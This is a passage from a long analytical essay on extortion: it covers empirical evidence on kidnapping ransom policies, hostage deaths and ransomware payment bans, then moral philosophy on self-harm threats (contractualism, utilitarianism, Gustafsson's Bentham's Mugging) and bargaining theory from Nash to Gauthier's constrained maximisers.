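Kidnappers may also not know about a government's policy or not believe it. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally disturbed, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans. Other kidnappers had reason to doubt the policy. In 2014 al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations with Qatar. Everyone involved denied that any ransom had been paid, but Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans, and other kidnappers could easily have concluded that one had been paid for Curtis.

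Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118 of the kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of these were criminal gangs seeking cash. Such gangs can ignore the American policy because it binds only the government, and families and employers remain free to pay and often do. Even a kidnapper with political demands may want something from another government, and may take an American in the hope that the United States will put pressure on that government.

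If a government pays a ransom and denies it, a database may record a refusal, which makes the difference between paying and refusing look smaller than it is. Concessions and kidnappings can also rise together because both depend on what the kidnappers want. A group that wants money will kidnap more people and collect more ransoms than a group that wants to kill its hostages. If ransom-seeking groups grew stronger in places where many Europeans worked, that would account for part of the increase that Brandt and colleagues attribute to concessions.

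Kidnappers also took few Americans, an average of about eight a year between 1970 and 2016. At that rate, chance alone would often produce a year with five or eleven. Even if a policy prevented a quarter of these kidnappings, its effect would be hard to detect without many years of data in which little else changed.

Jenkins considers the fate of kidnappers more important than ransom policy. Families in the United States usually pay criminal kidnappers, yet kidnappings for ransom are uncommon there because kidnappers expect the police to catch them. Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina responded to kidnappers' demands in different ways, but kidnappings declined in all three by the mid-1970s as their governments crushed the guerrilla groups, often with great brutality. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the prominence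 of religious fundamentalist groups. The two findings are compatible because killing some members of a group may not destroy it, and a kidnapper who hopes for martyrdom may fear prison more than death.

### What happens to the hostages

The evidence on how hostages fare is clearer. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding the United Kingdom), 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Similarly, Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

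Refusal to pay is probably not the only reason jihadists release American hostages less often. They were fighting the United States and its closest allies, and wanted revenge on them. Loertscher and Milton reply that France has a similar reputation among jihadists, yet they release French hostages much more often. The comparison is closer when the captors are the same. The Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) held four Americans in Syria. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held there.

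A kidnapper who holds people of several nationalities may even have a use for those whose governments refuse to pay. By killing an American, for example, he gives up no ransom and shows the other governments that he is serious, so they may pay more quickly.

The captors' motives and the availability of private money also matter. Under the same British government policy of refusing to pay, jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, but other kidnappers murdered only 6%. Jenkins suggests that some of these other kidnappers were groups outside the Middle East that wanted cash and got it from private parties.

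In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau from al-Qaeda's North African branch, President Sarkozy announced that France would pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid. They include Germaneau, whom his captors murdered, and four others who died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for attempted or threatened ones. One in five attempts to free hostages from jihadists was fatal to the hostage. Because France changed its approach to rescues and ransoms together, and continued to pay some ransoms, we cannot tell from these deaths what refusal alone would have done.

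### Ransomware and bans on payment

Ransomware should offer a better test of deterrence, because most of the criminals want only money. The victim asked to pay is usually also the hostage, but when criminals lock a hospital's records, its patients are hostages too. A legal ban on payment would commit the victims it covered to refusing, if they obeyed it. Italy and Colombia both outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins warns that such laws may just drive negotiations underground and turn hostages' families into criminals.

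A ban that covers only some victims deters only criminals who choose their victims. Suppose an attack costs 1 per victim and each victim who pays sends 40. The attack is profitable as long as more than one victim in 40 pays, so a criminal who infects computers at random has little reason to stop even if some of them belong to public bodies that are banned from paying. A criminal who targets hospitals covered by the ban has a reason to stop, but he may turn to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

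The British Home Office's consultation *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) suggested extending the ban on ransomware payments by central government departments to the whole public sector and to operators of critical national infrastructure. In July 2025 the government said it intended to go ahead and that other businesses would have to notify it before paying, but the announcement did not itself make payment illegal.

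Victims have been paying less even without a general ban. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransomware payments had fallen from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported that a quarter of the victims it dealt with in the last three months of 2024 had paid. Yet criminals listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. They may have attacked more people to make up for the lost income, but they mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists would grow as more victims refused even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

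### Captures and deaths together

New America's totals for 2001–2016 allow a rough comparison of how often kidnappers murder their hostages.

| Nationality | Taken | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

If paying leads to 87% more kidnappings, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, then kidnappers take 53 citizens of a country that refuses to pay for every 100 they would take if it paid. They would murder about five of the 53 at the British rate, or about ten at the American rate. If the country paid, they would murder about four of the 100, at the rate for other Westerners. Refusal would reduce the number of murders only if it prevented more than about 58% of kidnappings, using the British rate, or 77%, using the American rate.

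This calculation understates the benefit of refusing if captors would have murdered more Americans and Britons whatever their governments did, as some surely would. It also counts only murders, so it omits the months or years of captivity that the 47 people who were never kidnapped would have been spared. And it omits the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money, though Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

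## Threats of self-harm: contractualism and utilitarianism compared

Comparing ransom policies by how many people die under each is utilitarian. *Utilitarianism* is the view that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare. *Contractualism* is the view that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject, and it does not add up welfare across people. Philosophers have compared the two theories using an unusual kind of extortion, in which the person making the threat is also the hostage.

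### What each person could reject

T. M. Scanlon set out the modern version of contractualism in a 1982 article and in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). To find out whether an act is wrong, he considers a principle that would permit everyone to act that way and compares the objections that different people would have to it and to the alternatives. A person can reasonably reject the principle if it burdens him heavily and some alternative would burden nobody else as much.

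A drowning child could reject a principle that allowed people to walk past to keep their clothes dry, because a rescue would burden the passer-by only with wet clothes.

Scanlon compares objections to a principle one person at a time, so a million people with headaches have no stronger claim against someone who would otherwise die than one person with a headache has. Each objection must also concern what the principle would do to the person who makes it, so nobody can reject a principle just because it makes the world worse.

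Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* conveys the appeal of contractualism with an example about charity. Someone wants to move money from the Against Malaria Foundation to work on reducing threats to humanity's survival. He should imagine having to justify this to a very poor mother whose child may die as a result. There may be a good justification, but anyone who feels that he owes the mother one feels the appeal of contractualism.

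Scanlon also thinks that a person has a weaker objection to a harm if he had a good opportunity to avoid it. In one of his examples, a city has to move hazardous waste, so it fences off the site and warns the residents. A resident who climbs in out of curiosity has a weaker objection than one who never heard the warning.

### Jones and the twenty dollars

Johann Frick's *What We Owe to Hypocrites* (2016) describes a man called Jones who has no dependents or friends. Jones comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you pay him $20.

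Contractualism seems to let you close the door. Judged by the losses alone, Jones seems to have a much stronger objection to a principle that lets you refuse, since he would lose his life and you would lose only $20. But he can hardly complain to you about a death that he could prevent by putting down the gun, and he has no family or friends to complain in his place.

Frick's subtitle, *Contractualism and the Speaker-Relativity of Justification*, refers to the idea that whether someone can use an argument may depend on who they are. In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could give the parents the same advice, but it is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because he is keeping the child from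 them.

Frick thinks that refusing to pay Jones would be wrong, because we ought to prevent an awful outcome if doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice and nothing else of comparable moral importance is at stake. He concludes that contractualism can't explain every kind of wrongness, because Jones's death is bad even if nobody is in a position to object to it. Contractualists would need to borrow the consequentialist idea that outcomes can be good or bad in themselves.

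This argument depends almost entirely on the judgement that you must pay Jones. Frick offers little support for that judgement beyond its intuitive appeal, so a contractualist who doesn't share it can accept that refusing is permissible.

### Responsibility for one's own safety

Some philosophers have replied to Frick that contractualism gets the case right and that utilitarians should be worried instead. They first set aside several features that could affect people's reactions. Jones must be rational, since anyone would try to help a suicidal man. He must not need the $20, since you might owe it to him anyway if he did. You may also have selfish reasons to pay, such as not wanting a death on your doorstep, but these don't create a moral duty. Jones must also still be free to change his mind after you refuse.

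Even these critics doubt that a man could be both rational and determined enough to carry out the threat, but they accept the case for the sake of argument and then vary it.

| Case | What may happen if you refuse | Must you give in, according to the critics? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Jones shoots himself | No |
| Jones and Smith | Jones shoots Smith | Yes |
| Bomb Belt | A bomb that Jones has strapped to himself, and cannot remove, kills him | Yes |
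| Silent Jones | Jones, who has made no threat, kills himself | No |
| Neighbor | Jones smashes his own expensive new car because you won't mow his lawn | No |
| Cutting | Jones shoots himself because you won't cut off your little finger | No |

In the original case, Jones has complete control over whether anyone dies. He has the same control in the Jones and Smith case, yet the critics think you should pay to save Smith. So Jones's control alone can't explain why you may refuse the original demand.

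Bomb Belt tests whether it matters that Jones created the danger himself. He has designed the belt so that only a $20 bill in the trigger mechanism is certain to stop it. The critics think you should still insert the money, even though he is to blame, because he can no longer save himself. They would pay more, and more willingly, to save Smith than to save Jones, so being to blame seems to weaken Jones's claim to help, but it isn't enough to justify letting him die.

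One might say that you may refuse only when Jones both controls the outcome and is to blame for the danger. The critics reject this because they see no reason why two factors that each matter so little should be decisive together.

They propose that rational people have a special responsibility for their own welfare. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, describes a similar principle, that people are generally responsible for their own interests when they can protect those interests without unreasonable burdens or barriers, and that a mere threat can't transfer this responsibility to someone else. Jones can save his own life by doing nothing, so saving it is his responsibility. By contrast, Smith can't protect himself from Jones's gun, nor can Jones protect himself from a bomb he can't remove.

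The critics compare this to multiplying by zero. If Jones can protect himself without giving anything up, you have no duty to do it for him, no matter how terrible the harm or how small the demand. But your duty can change within seconds. If you close the door and Jones shoots himself but survives, he needs help that he can't give himself, and you must try to save him.

In the Silent Jones example, Jones has said nothing, but you somehow know that he may kill himself unless you give him $20, or even say a kind word. He loses nothing by staying alive, so by the critics' principle you don't owe him the money or even the kind word. The critics reply that in real life you would suspect that he was ill, and would then have to help. That is a good reason to be kind to such people, but in the example Jones is perfectly well.

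In another of the critics' cases, Jones threatens to jump into shark-filled water unless you do a silly dance. The critics feel some pull towards dancing but think you may refuse, since Jones remains free to stay out of the water. They don't claim that dancing, or paying the $20, would be wrong.

A contractualist can accept a principle of self-responsibility for Scanlon's reason, that Jones has only a weak objection to a harm he can easily avoid. You also have an objection to the alternative, which would let any stranger take charge of your time and money. But Jones's objection could still outweigh yours if yours were weaker. If he wanted only a kind word, and nobody would ever ask you for another, you would have almost nothing to object to. A contractualist could then conclude that you should say it, while the critics' principle would still let you keep quiet. The critics base their principle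 on people's capacity to run their own lives rather than on contractualism, and say that other non-utilitarian theories could probably accept it too.

Lai argues that the principle works differently when people threaten to harm themselves in protest, as hunger strikers do. Unjust conditions can make it unreasonably hard for protesters to protect their own interests. The protest's targets may also already have a duty to do what the protesters demand. If you had borrowed $20 from Jones and never repaid it, you would owe him the money whether or not he threatened you. Lai concludes that the targets of a protest can be responsible for harm protesters do to themselves.

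### Must a utilitarian pay?

Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences. Suppose Jones's death would be as bad as the loss of $1 million. An act utilitarian who considered only the immediate consequences would pay him $20 if the chance that he would otherwise shoot himself was above one in 50,000. She would also mow the lawn in Neighbor, because a couple of hours of gardening is less bad than the loss of an expensive car. In Cutting, she would give up her finger, which she could remove painlessly under local anaesthetic, unless Jones was very unlikely to shoot.

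The critics find these conclusions absurd. A utilitarian might answer that people resist them only because they don't believe morality could ever require someone to give up a finger. But the critics point out that people would be more willing to accept such a duty if giving up the finger would save Smith. If so, it matters to people that Jones is threatening himself.

The critics also imagine a childless couple who will kill themselves unless a single parent gives them her baby. If the child would have an equally good life with the couple, and the parent's loss would be less bad than the couple's deaths, an act utilitarian should tell her to hand over the baby.

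Utilitarians can reply that if Jones gets his $20, he may make the threat again, and others may copy him. The critics respond by supposing that everyone knows there will only ever be one such threat, in which case an act utilitarian must pay.

The force of this objection depends on how much we trust our reactions to such a case. A utilitarian can accept that paying is right in this case and explain our reluctance as a habit suited to a world where people learn that extortion works. But the critics can reply that the demand in Neighbor still seems outrageous when we know nobody will repeat it.

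They also doubt that future incentives would justify refusal in the real world. When you pay Jones, he gains what you lose, so the payment does little harm to total welfare. Refusing may just send him to the next house. If thirty people in a row each refuse to give him $20 and he then shoots himself, their refusals have saved $600 in total and led to his death.

The critics add that there would probably be few people like Jones, because his scheme is so dangerous. If he values his own life at $1 million and will certainly shoot himself when anyone refuses, he can expect to lose if more than about one household in 50,000 would refuse. Even if he carries out only 1% of his threats, that threshold rises only to about one in 500. A utilitarian could therefore deter him by refusing very occasionally, if he was rational and knew her policy. But plenty of other people would refuse anyway, so her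 own refusals would probably deter hardly anyone.

*Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022) presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. The mugger sees from Bentham's lapel pin that he is a utilitarian and asks him for ten pounds. Bentham refuses because he could do more good with the money. The mugger then promises to cut off one of his own fingers unless Bentham pays, and explains that he would have to do it because he is a deontologist and believes in duties such as keeping promises. When Bentham worries about encouraging copycats, the mugger offers to keep the payment secret. Bentham gives in after the mugger raises the threat to two fingers.

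Secrecy prevents copycats, but the mugger still knows that the scheme worked, so he comes back. By then Bentham has stopped wearing the pin because it had become too expensive. Like any altruist who expects threats, he has concluded that he can lose less if threateners don't know he cares.

Like any altruist with good causes to fund, a utilitarian would also limit what she pays Jones because of Bentham's first objection. But she would set that limit by comparing Jones's life with others she could save, and it makes no difference to her that he is threatening his own life.

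### Rules for everyone

*Rule utilitarians* judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences. A public rule against paying could discourage people like Jones from making threats, which seems to give rule utilitarians a reason to refuse him. But if everyone knew that there was only one such person and that he would make only one threat, the best rule would be to pay him.

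When there could be many extortionists, the answer depends on how many each rule would attract. A rule of paying would attract more than a rule of refusing, perhaps so many that they drove everyone else to the brink of starvation. But under a rule of refusing, some of those who made threats anyway would die. Suppose each threat causes distress as bad as the loss of $100, and a death is again as bad as the loss of $1 million. Refusing is then the better rule only if it prevents more than 10,000 threats for every death it allows. Nobody knows whether it would, and Frick's critics leave the question open.

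Gustafsson shows that rule utilitarians can be exploited in other ways. When the mugger returns, Bentham follows whatever rule would be best if everyone obeyed it. The finger scheme no longer works, because it would be best if Bentham kept his money and the mugger kept his finger. The mugger then asks for ten pounds to take a course that would turn him into an effective altruist. It would be best if Bentham paid and the mugger took the course, so Bentham must pay under his rule, even though the mugger admits that he would keep the money.

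Bentham then switches to the rules that would be best if the overwhelming majority accepted them, which allows for some people disobeying. The mugger announces that he would accept any rules that the overwhelming majority accepted. He can safely say this because the majority won't accept them. Bentham must again plan for a mugger who cooperates, although the real one won't. A public refusal to pay extortionists avoids this problem if people choose it for its effects on how extortionists actually behave.

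Sunstein (2026), in *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, raises a similar problem for institutions, using the Trump administration's efforts in 2025 to punish and control law firms and universities. An institution that weighs only the consequences of its own choice may decide to give in, although all of them might do better if they all resisted. Sunstein thinks they may need a shared rule of resistance, but warns that such a rule is not guaranteed to achieve anything.

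### When the threatener cannot turn back

After giving up on rules, Bentham tries a form of act utilitarianism that ignores harm people can still prevent for themselves. Gustafsson takes the idea from the philosopher Peter Graham, and it works much like the critics' principle of self-responsibility. The mugger can still decide to keep his finger, so Bentham no longer has to pay.

The mugger leaves and makes a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the mugger's finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer prevent the harm, so it counts again under Bentham's new theory. Frick's critics face the same problem, because they think you should pay in Bomb Belt, where Jones has also given up control over whether he lives.

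The principle of self-responsibility is a poor defence against a determined extortionist. You may refuse Jones because he is free to change his mind, but that freedom also makes his threat hard to believe. If he gives it up, by strapping on a bomb or hiring a thug, his threat becomes more credible and you acquire a duty to pay. An extortionist who knew that his targets followed this principle would have a reason to commit himself in this way.

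Bentham could ignore every harm that someone could have avoided by choosing differently in the past. That would defeat the mugger's arrangement with the thug, but it would also let Bentham walk past a drowning man who had gone swimming by choice, so he rejects it. He could instead ignore only the harms that people arrange to demand something. This would let him save the swimmer and refuse the mugger, but he would also have to let Jones die in Bomb Belt.

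In the end, Bentham adopts a version of act utilitarianism that forbids any act that would leave him open to blatant muggings, threats or blackmail. When the mugger asks what counts as a mugging, Bentham says he knows one when he sees one. The mugger objects that the new theory is ad hoc and doesn't explain why Bentham should refuse. Anyone who adopted it would also need a baseline for telling threats from offers.

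### When the hostage is someone else

Self-responsibility gives a target no reason to refuse in an ordinary kidnapping. Like Smith, the hostage cannot protect himself, and the critics think you should pay to save Smith. Eugene Volokh argues that American law usually, though not consistently, recognises a right to defy criminals' demands, and he traces it through several areas, including negligence and self-defence. Even if the law protects someone who refuses, the hostage may still have a moral complaint against the person who refused.

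If we consider only one threat, contractualism favours Smith. He would die if you refused, and you would lose $20 if you paid, so he could reasonably reject a principle that let you refuse. But a public rule of refusal also affects people whom kidnappers might later take. Some of them will stay free because of the rule, and a contractualist must consider their objections to a rule of paying.

Suppose a million travellers face the same risk of kidnapping (the numbers are invented). If everyone pays ransoms, kidnappers take 100 travellers and 5% of the captives die. If everyone refuses, kidnappers take 20, but 40% of the captives die.

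| Public rule | Kidnappings | Share of hostages who die | Expected deaths | Each traveller's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 in a million |
| Refuse, with moderate deterrence | 20 | 40% | 8 | 8 in a million |
| Refuse, with stronger deterrence | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 4.8 in a million |

Refusal with moderate deterrence prevents four out of five kidnappings but still raises every traveller's risk of death. If death were all that mattered, any traveller could reasonably reject this policy before anyone had been kidnapped. Refusal leads to fewer expected deaths than payment only if it reduces the number of kidnappings to 12 or fewer, since 13 kidnappings would lead to 5.2 expected deaths.

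Travellers also have reason to avoid captivity itself. If everyone pays, 95 hostages are held captive and survive, compared with 12 if everyone refuses and kidnappers take 20. If surviving a kidnapping is more than about 3.6% as bad as dying, each traveller would do better under a rule of refusal, even though it increases the risk of death. Whether a potential hostage could reject the rule may therefore depend as much on how bad captivity is as on how many kidnappings refusal prevents.

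*Ex ante* contractualism judges a rule by the risks each person faces before anyone knows who will suffer. Frick has defended it in other work. One objection is that it brings back the adding up of harms across people that contractualists wanted to avoid. If all travellers face the same risk, the rule that gives each the lowest risk of death also causes the fewest deaths, so a contractualist and a rule utilitarian would choose the same rule.

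Contractualism and utilitarianism can disagree if some people are at much greater risk than others. Suppose a rule of refusal reduces kidnappings to 12, but ten of the victims are from a group of 1,000 aid workers, ten of whom would be kidnapped under either rule. Refusal still lowers the expected number of deaths from 5 to 4.8, so a rule utilitarian who counted only deaths would choose it. But it raises each aid worker's risk of death from 0.5 to 4 in 1,000, while lowering everyone else's by less than 4 in a million. The aid workers therefore have a much stronger objection than anyone else. Their objection may be somewhat weaker if they knew the danger when they chose the work, but the rule gives them none of the protection it gives to others.

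A person already held by kidnappers has an even stronger objection to refusing. She has a 40% chance of dying if everyone refuses and a 5% chance if everyone pays. Deterrence can no longer help her, so she would object just as strongly if the rule had reduced the number of kidnappings to one. The expected number of deaths would then be 0.4, compared with 5 if everyone paid. But no free traveller could have as strong an objection to paying, because it would raise each one's risk of death by less than 5 in a million. If contractualists compared only her objection with each traveller's, they could never justify refusing.

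But that comparison omits the people whom kidnappers would take because others had paid. About five hostages die under a rule of paying, and most of them would have stayed free under an effective rule of refusal. Each of these five loses as much as a hostage who dies because nobody would pay. We don't know in advance who they will be, so the current hostage's objection can defeat the rule of refusal only if it counts for more because we know who she is.

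Someone who refuses to pay a ransom could tell the hostage that the rule against paying made her safer until she was kidnapped, and that she would have had good reason to accept it before then. That may be a fair answer to an ordinary traveller if the rule was public and deterred enough kidnappers. He can't say the same to an aid worker whom kidnappers would have taken whatever the rule was.

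## Morality as rational agreement, and whether threats count in the bargain

Contractualists listen to the hostage and the aid worker because they think everyone deserves a justification, whether or not anyone needs their help. Contractarians usually assume less. They start with people who pursue their own ends and ask which rules all of them would accept because each gains by the agreement. Even a selfish person would have a reason to follow these rules. But what people accept in a bargain depends on what they get if the talks fail, so anyone who can make failure worse for the others can hold out for better terms. If threats count, the moral rules may favour whoever can do the most harm.

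### What a threat is worth in a bargain

*Credible Threats in Negotiations*, a book on bargaining theory, treats negotiations without threats as the natural benchmark. It contrasts them with negotiations in which, for example, a union can announce a strike or a country can start a trade war. The standard way to measure the difference threats make comes from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier work on bargaining to include threats.

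In Nash's model, each player first commits to what he will do if they fail to agree. The payoffs from carrying out these threats are the *disagreement point*. The players then bargain, and they carry out their threats only if the bargaining fails. Nash's 1950 version of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, derived the solution both from a list of properties that any solution should have and from a model of the negotiation.

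The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Suppose they can divide a total of v however they like, and would get d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. If the first player gets x, the product is

(x − d₁)(v − x − d₂).

Setting its slope to zero gives

x = v/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each player gets half the total, plus half the difference between his own disagreement payoff and the other's. If the total is 10 and both would get nothing without an agreement, they get 5 each. If the first player has a threat that would leave him at −1 and the other at −7, he gets 8 and the other gets 2, so he gains 3 without carrying out the threat.

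By this formula, a threat benefits the threatener only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Schelling rejected that condition, but he was thinking of a threatener who makes one fixed demand and refuses to negotiate. Nash's players bargain over the price of calling the threat off. Pressing Alice's button would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Under Nash's rule she collects half the difference, $4,750, while a fixed demand could have got her almost $10,000.

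Altruism weakens a bargainer in the same way. If the button destroys Carol's $10,000 and Bob's altruistic weight is 0.3, the disagreement point is a loss of $3,000 for him and $500 for Alice, and he pays $1,250. Each additional 0.1 of weight on Carol's losses raises his payment by $500. If his weight were below 0.05, the threat would gain Alice nothing.

When both sides have threats, the threats can cancel out. Suppose each player can make the other lose 7 by losing 1 himself. Failure to agree would then leave both at −8, so they again settle on 5 each. Neither can safely give up his threat, because he would get only 2 if the other kept his. But if the talks break down, both lose 8, whereas without the threats they would have lost nothing.

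Threats also matter less when the players cannot freely transfer payoffs to each other. In an example in *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021), both players get 2 under the best even agreement, and either can gain more only if the other loses twice that amount. With a disagreement payoff of −2 each, Nash's rule selects the even agreement. It would select the same agreement even if the first player could lower the other's disagreement payoff to −6 without lowering his own.

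Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman extended Nash's solution to any number of players. As *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) explains, they measure the "threat power" of each group over everyone else, and one of their axioms gives all players zero if no group has threat power. Another gives zero to any player whose choices can neither raise nor lower anyone's payoff.

### Rawls's objection

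In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other. The trumpeter would rather both played at once than neither, while the pianist would rather neither played. The trumpeter can therefore credibly threaten to play at the same time as the pianist, and Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings to the pianist's 17.

John Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that distributing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He returned to the point in *Justice as Fairness*, arguing that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Rawls removes them by imagining people who choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance". These people don't know who they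 are, so they can't know what advantages they have or use them in bargaining.

A contractarian can't adopt this objection just because it is intuitive. Wage negotiations and many other accepted practices reflect what each side could do to the other. And if morality has to benefit everyone who follows it, powerful people will ask why they should accept less than their power could get them.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

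David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational and impartial limit on the pursuit of one's own interest. Gauthier uses no veil of ignorance. The people in his theory know who they are and what they have, and may care about nobody else. They want rules because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they all do worse when each pursues his own interest directly.

They also need a reason to keep the rules once others have done so. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for himself at each moment. Gauthier's *constrained maximiser* keeps to fair joint plans with people disposed to do the same, and pursues his own interest with everyone else. In MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the most utility one can get in practice, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once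 one has it.

Whether the disposition benefits the people who have it depends on how well they can recognise each other's dispositions. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs can be scaled so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1, being exploited gives 0, mutual defection gives a, and mutual cooperation gives a larger amount, b. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability q he mistakes her for one of his own kind and is exploited.

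A constrained maximiser's average payoff is then

a + rp(b − a) − (1 − r)qa,

and a straightforward maximiser's is

a + rq(1 − a).

Constrained maximisation pays better when

p/q > (1 − a)/(b − a) + (1 − r)a/[r(b − a)].

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what cooperation gains, and the second allows for the risk of meeting a cheat. If a is 1/3, b is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the two terms are 2 and 1, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are constrained maximisers, it must be more than 11 times as likely. With these values of a and b, the ratio must always exceed 2, because a cheat gains whenever a constrained maximiser mistakes him for another, even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser.

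Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning only partly readable, and hoped this would be enough for constrained maximisers to recognise one another. It may be enough among neighbours but not among strangers, and a skilled liar has less reason than others to become a constrained maximiser. Programs that can read each other's code could recognise each other's dispositions far more reliably. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) adds that Gauthier doesn't explain how anyone comes to internalise the disposition to be a constrained maximiser.

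An unconditional altruist cooperates without needing to know anyone's disposition, but she does worse than a constrained maximiser. If everyone can recognise everyone else's disposition and half of the others are constrained maximisers, then with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximiser gets 3 from his own kind and 1 from the rest, an average of 2. The altruist gets 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, and each straightforward maximiser she meets gets 5. By Gauthier's definition, constrained maximisers cooperate with her too. But she would cooperate whatever they did, so his argument gives them no reason to pass up the 5 they could get by exploiting her.

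A constrained maximiser also gives a threatener less leverage. His sacrifices depend on what his partner is disposed to do, so nobody can obtain them by seizing a stranger. But Gauthier lets people care about whatever they like, and if a constrained maximiser loves his children, a kidnapper can still demand a ransom for them. Constrained maximisation does not include a policy of refusing threats. Since the kidnapper is not a partner in any fair plan, the father pursues his own ends, and he should therefore pay whenever αqH is greater than D.

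### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier still had to define the parties' starting positions in the bargain. If they started with whatever each could seize by force, a robber could keep his loot and bargain for more. Gauthier rules this out with the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. He judges whether someone is worse off by comparing her position with what it would have been without the other party. A person may still worsen another's position if that is the only way to avoid worsening his own.

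This gives a third baseline for telling threats from offers, alongside Nozick's two. Alice's proposal is a threat because Bob would have his $10,000 without her, and the slave owner's is a threat because nobody would beat the slave without him. But the passer-by who demands $1,000 at the pond is making an offer, even if he would normally have rescued the child for nothing, because the child would have drowned without him. A strike isn't a threat by this baseline either, at least in simple cases, because a firm whose workers stay at home is no worse off than if they did not exist.

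An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a master and a slave would each have 4 if they had never met. By force, the master gets 5 and leaves the slave with nothing. If they cooperated freely, they would have 12 to divide. Gauthier's rule for dividing gains can differ from Nash's, but when the parties can divide a total in any proportion, both rules split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

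| Starting point | Master has | Slave has | Master's share of 12 | Slave's share of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither affects the other | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Gauthier argues that nobody has good reason to keep a bargain that merely continues the effects of force. Once the master has put away his whip, the former slave gets a payoff of 4 if he leaves and 3.5 if he keeps serving, so he does better by leaving. The master can foresee this, so he has a reason to offer terms that the former slave will keep voluntarily.

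That works only if the master cannot return to coercion and fair terms are better for him than coercion. If force brought him 7 instead of 5, he would refuse an equal division, which gives him 6, and the slave would gain nothing by insisting on it. Gauthier accepts that someone in the slave's position should then acquiesce in worse terms, though he does not regard this as full compliance with a fair agreement. He also says that his argument assumes parties who are roughly equal in technology. The proviso therefore fails to rule out coercion where the stronger party gains most from it.

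### Can the bargainers agree not to threaten?

Gauthier gives a separate reason for ignoring threats that nobody has yet carried out. Once cooperation has broken down, a rational threatener, like Alice before she made her deposit, would not carry out a threat that would leave him worse off, so the others can ignore it.

But constrained maximisers are by definition people who can bind themselves to acts that will not be in their interest when the time comes. If they can bind themselves to return a favour, Gauthier needs to explain why they cannot also bind themselves to carry out a threat of revenge.

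Gauthier also argues that threats are bad for both sides overall, so rational people would agree to give them up. This is convincing when both sides' threats are equally strong. The two players who could each inflict a loss of 7 each get 5 whether they keep their threats or drop them, and dropping them protects both from that loss if the talks fail.

The argument is less convincing when only one side has a threat. In the earlier example, the stronger player gets 8 with his threat and 5 without it. Suppose the talks fail with probability f whether or not he has the threat. He averages 8(1 − f) − f with it and 5(1 − f) without it, so he prefers to keep it unless the talks fail more than three-quarters of the time. Someone with an equal chance of being either player would average 5(1 − f) − 4f with the threat and 5(1 − f) without it, and so would want to abolish it if there were any chance of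 the talks failing. But that person is reasoning from behind Rawls's veil, and Gauthier's bargainers know which player they are.

The weaker player could commit to rejecting any bargain that rests on a threat, but the stronger player could equally commit to rejecting any bargain that doesn't. Self-interest alone doesn't show that both should commit to the proviso.

Most people have also never taken part in such a bargain. A person may have good reason to keep an agreement that he made and profited from, but that doesn't give him reason to keep every agreement he would have made in some situation. If an eccentric had once offered him a fortune to promise to shave his head today, he would have accepted, but since no one made the offer, he has no reason to shave it. In 2013 Gauthier replied that keeping to the terms of the imagined bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association.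 Many people find that ideal attractive, but a purely self-interested person need not.

### People with nothing to offer

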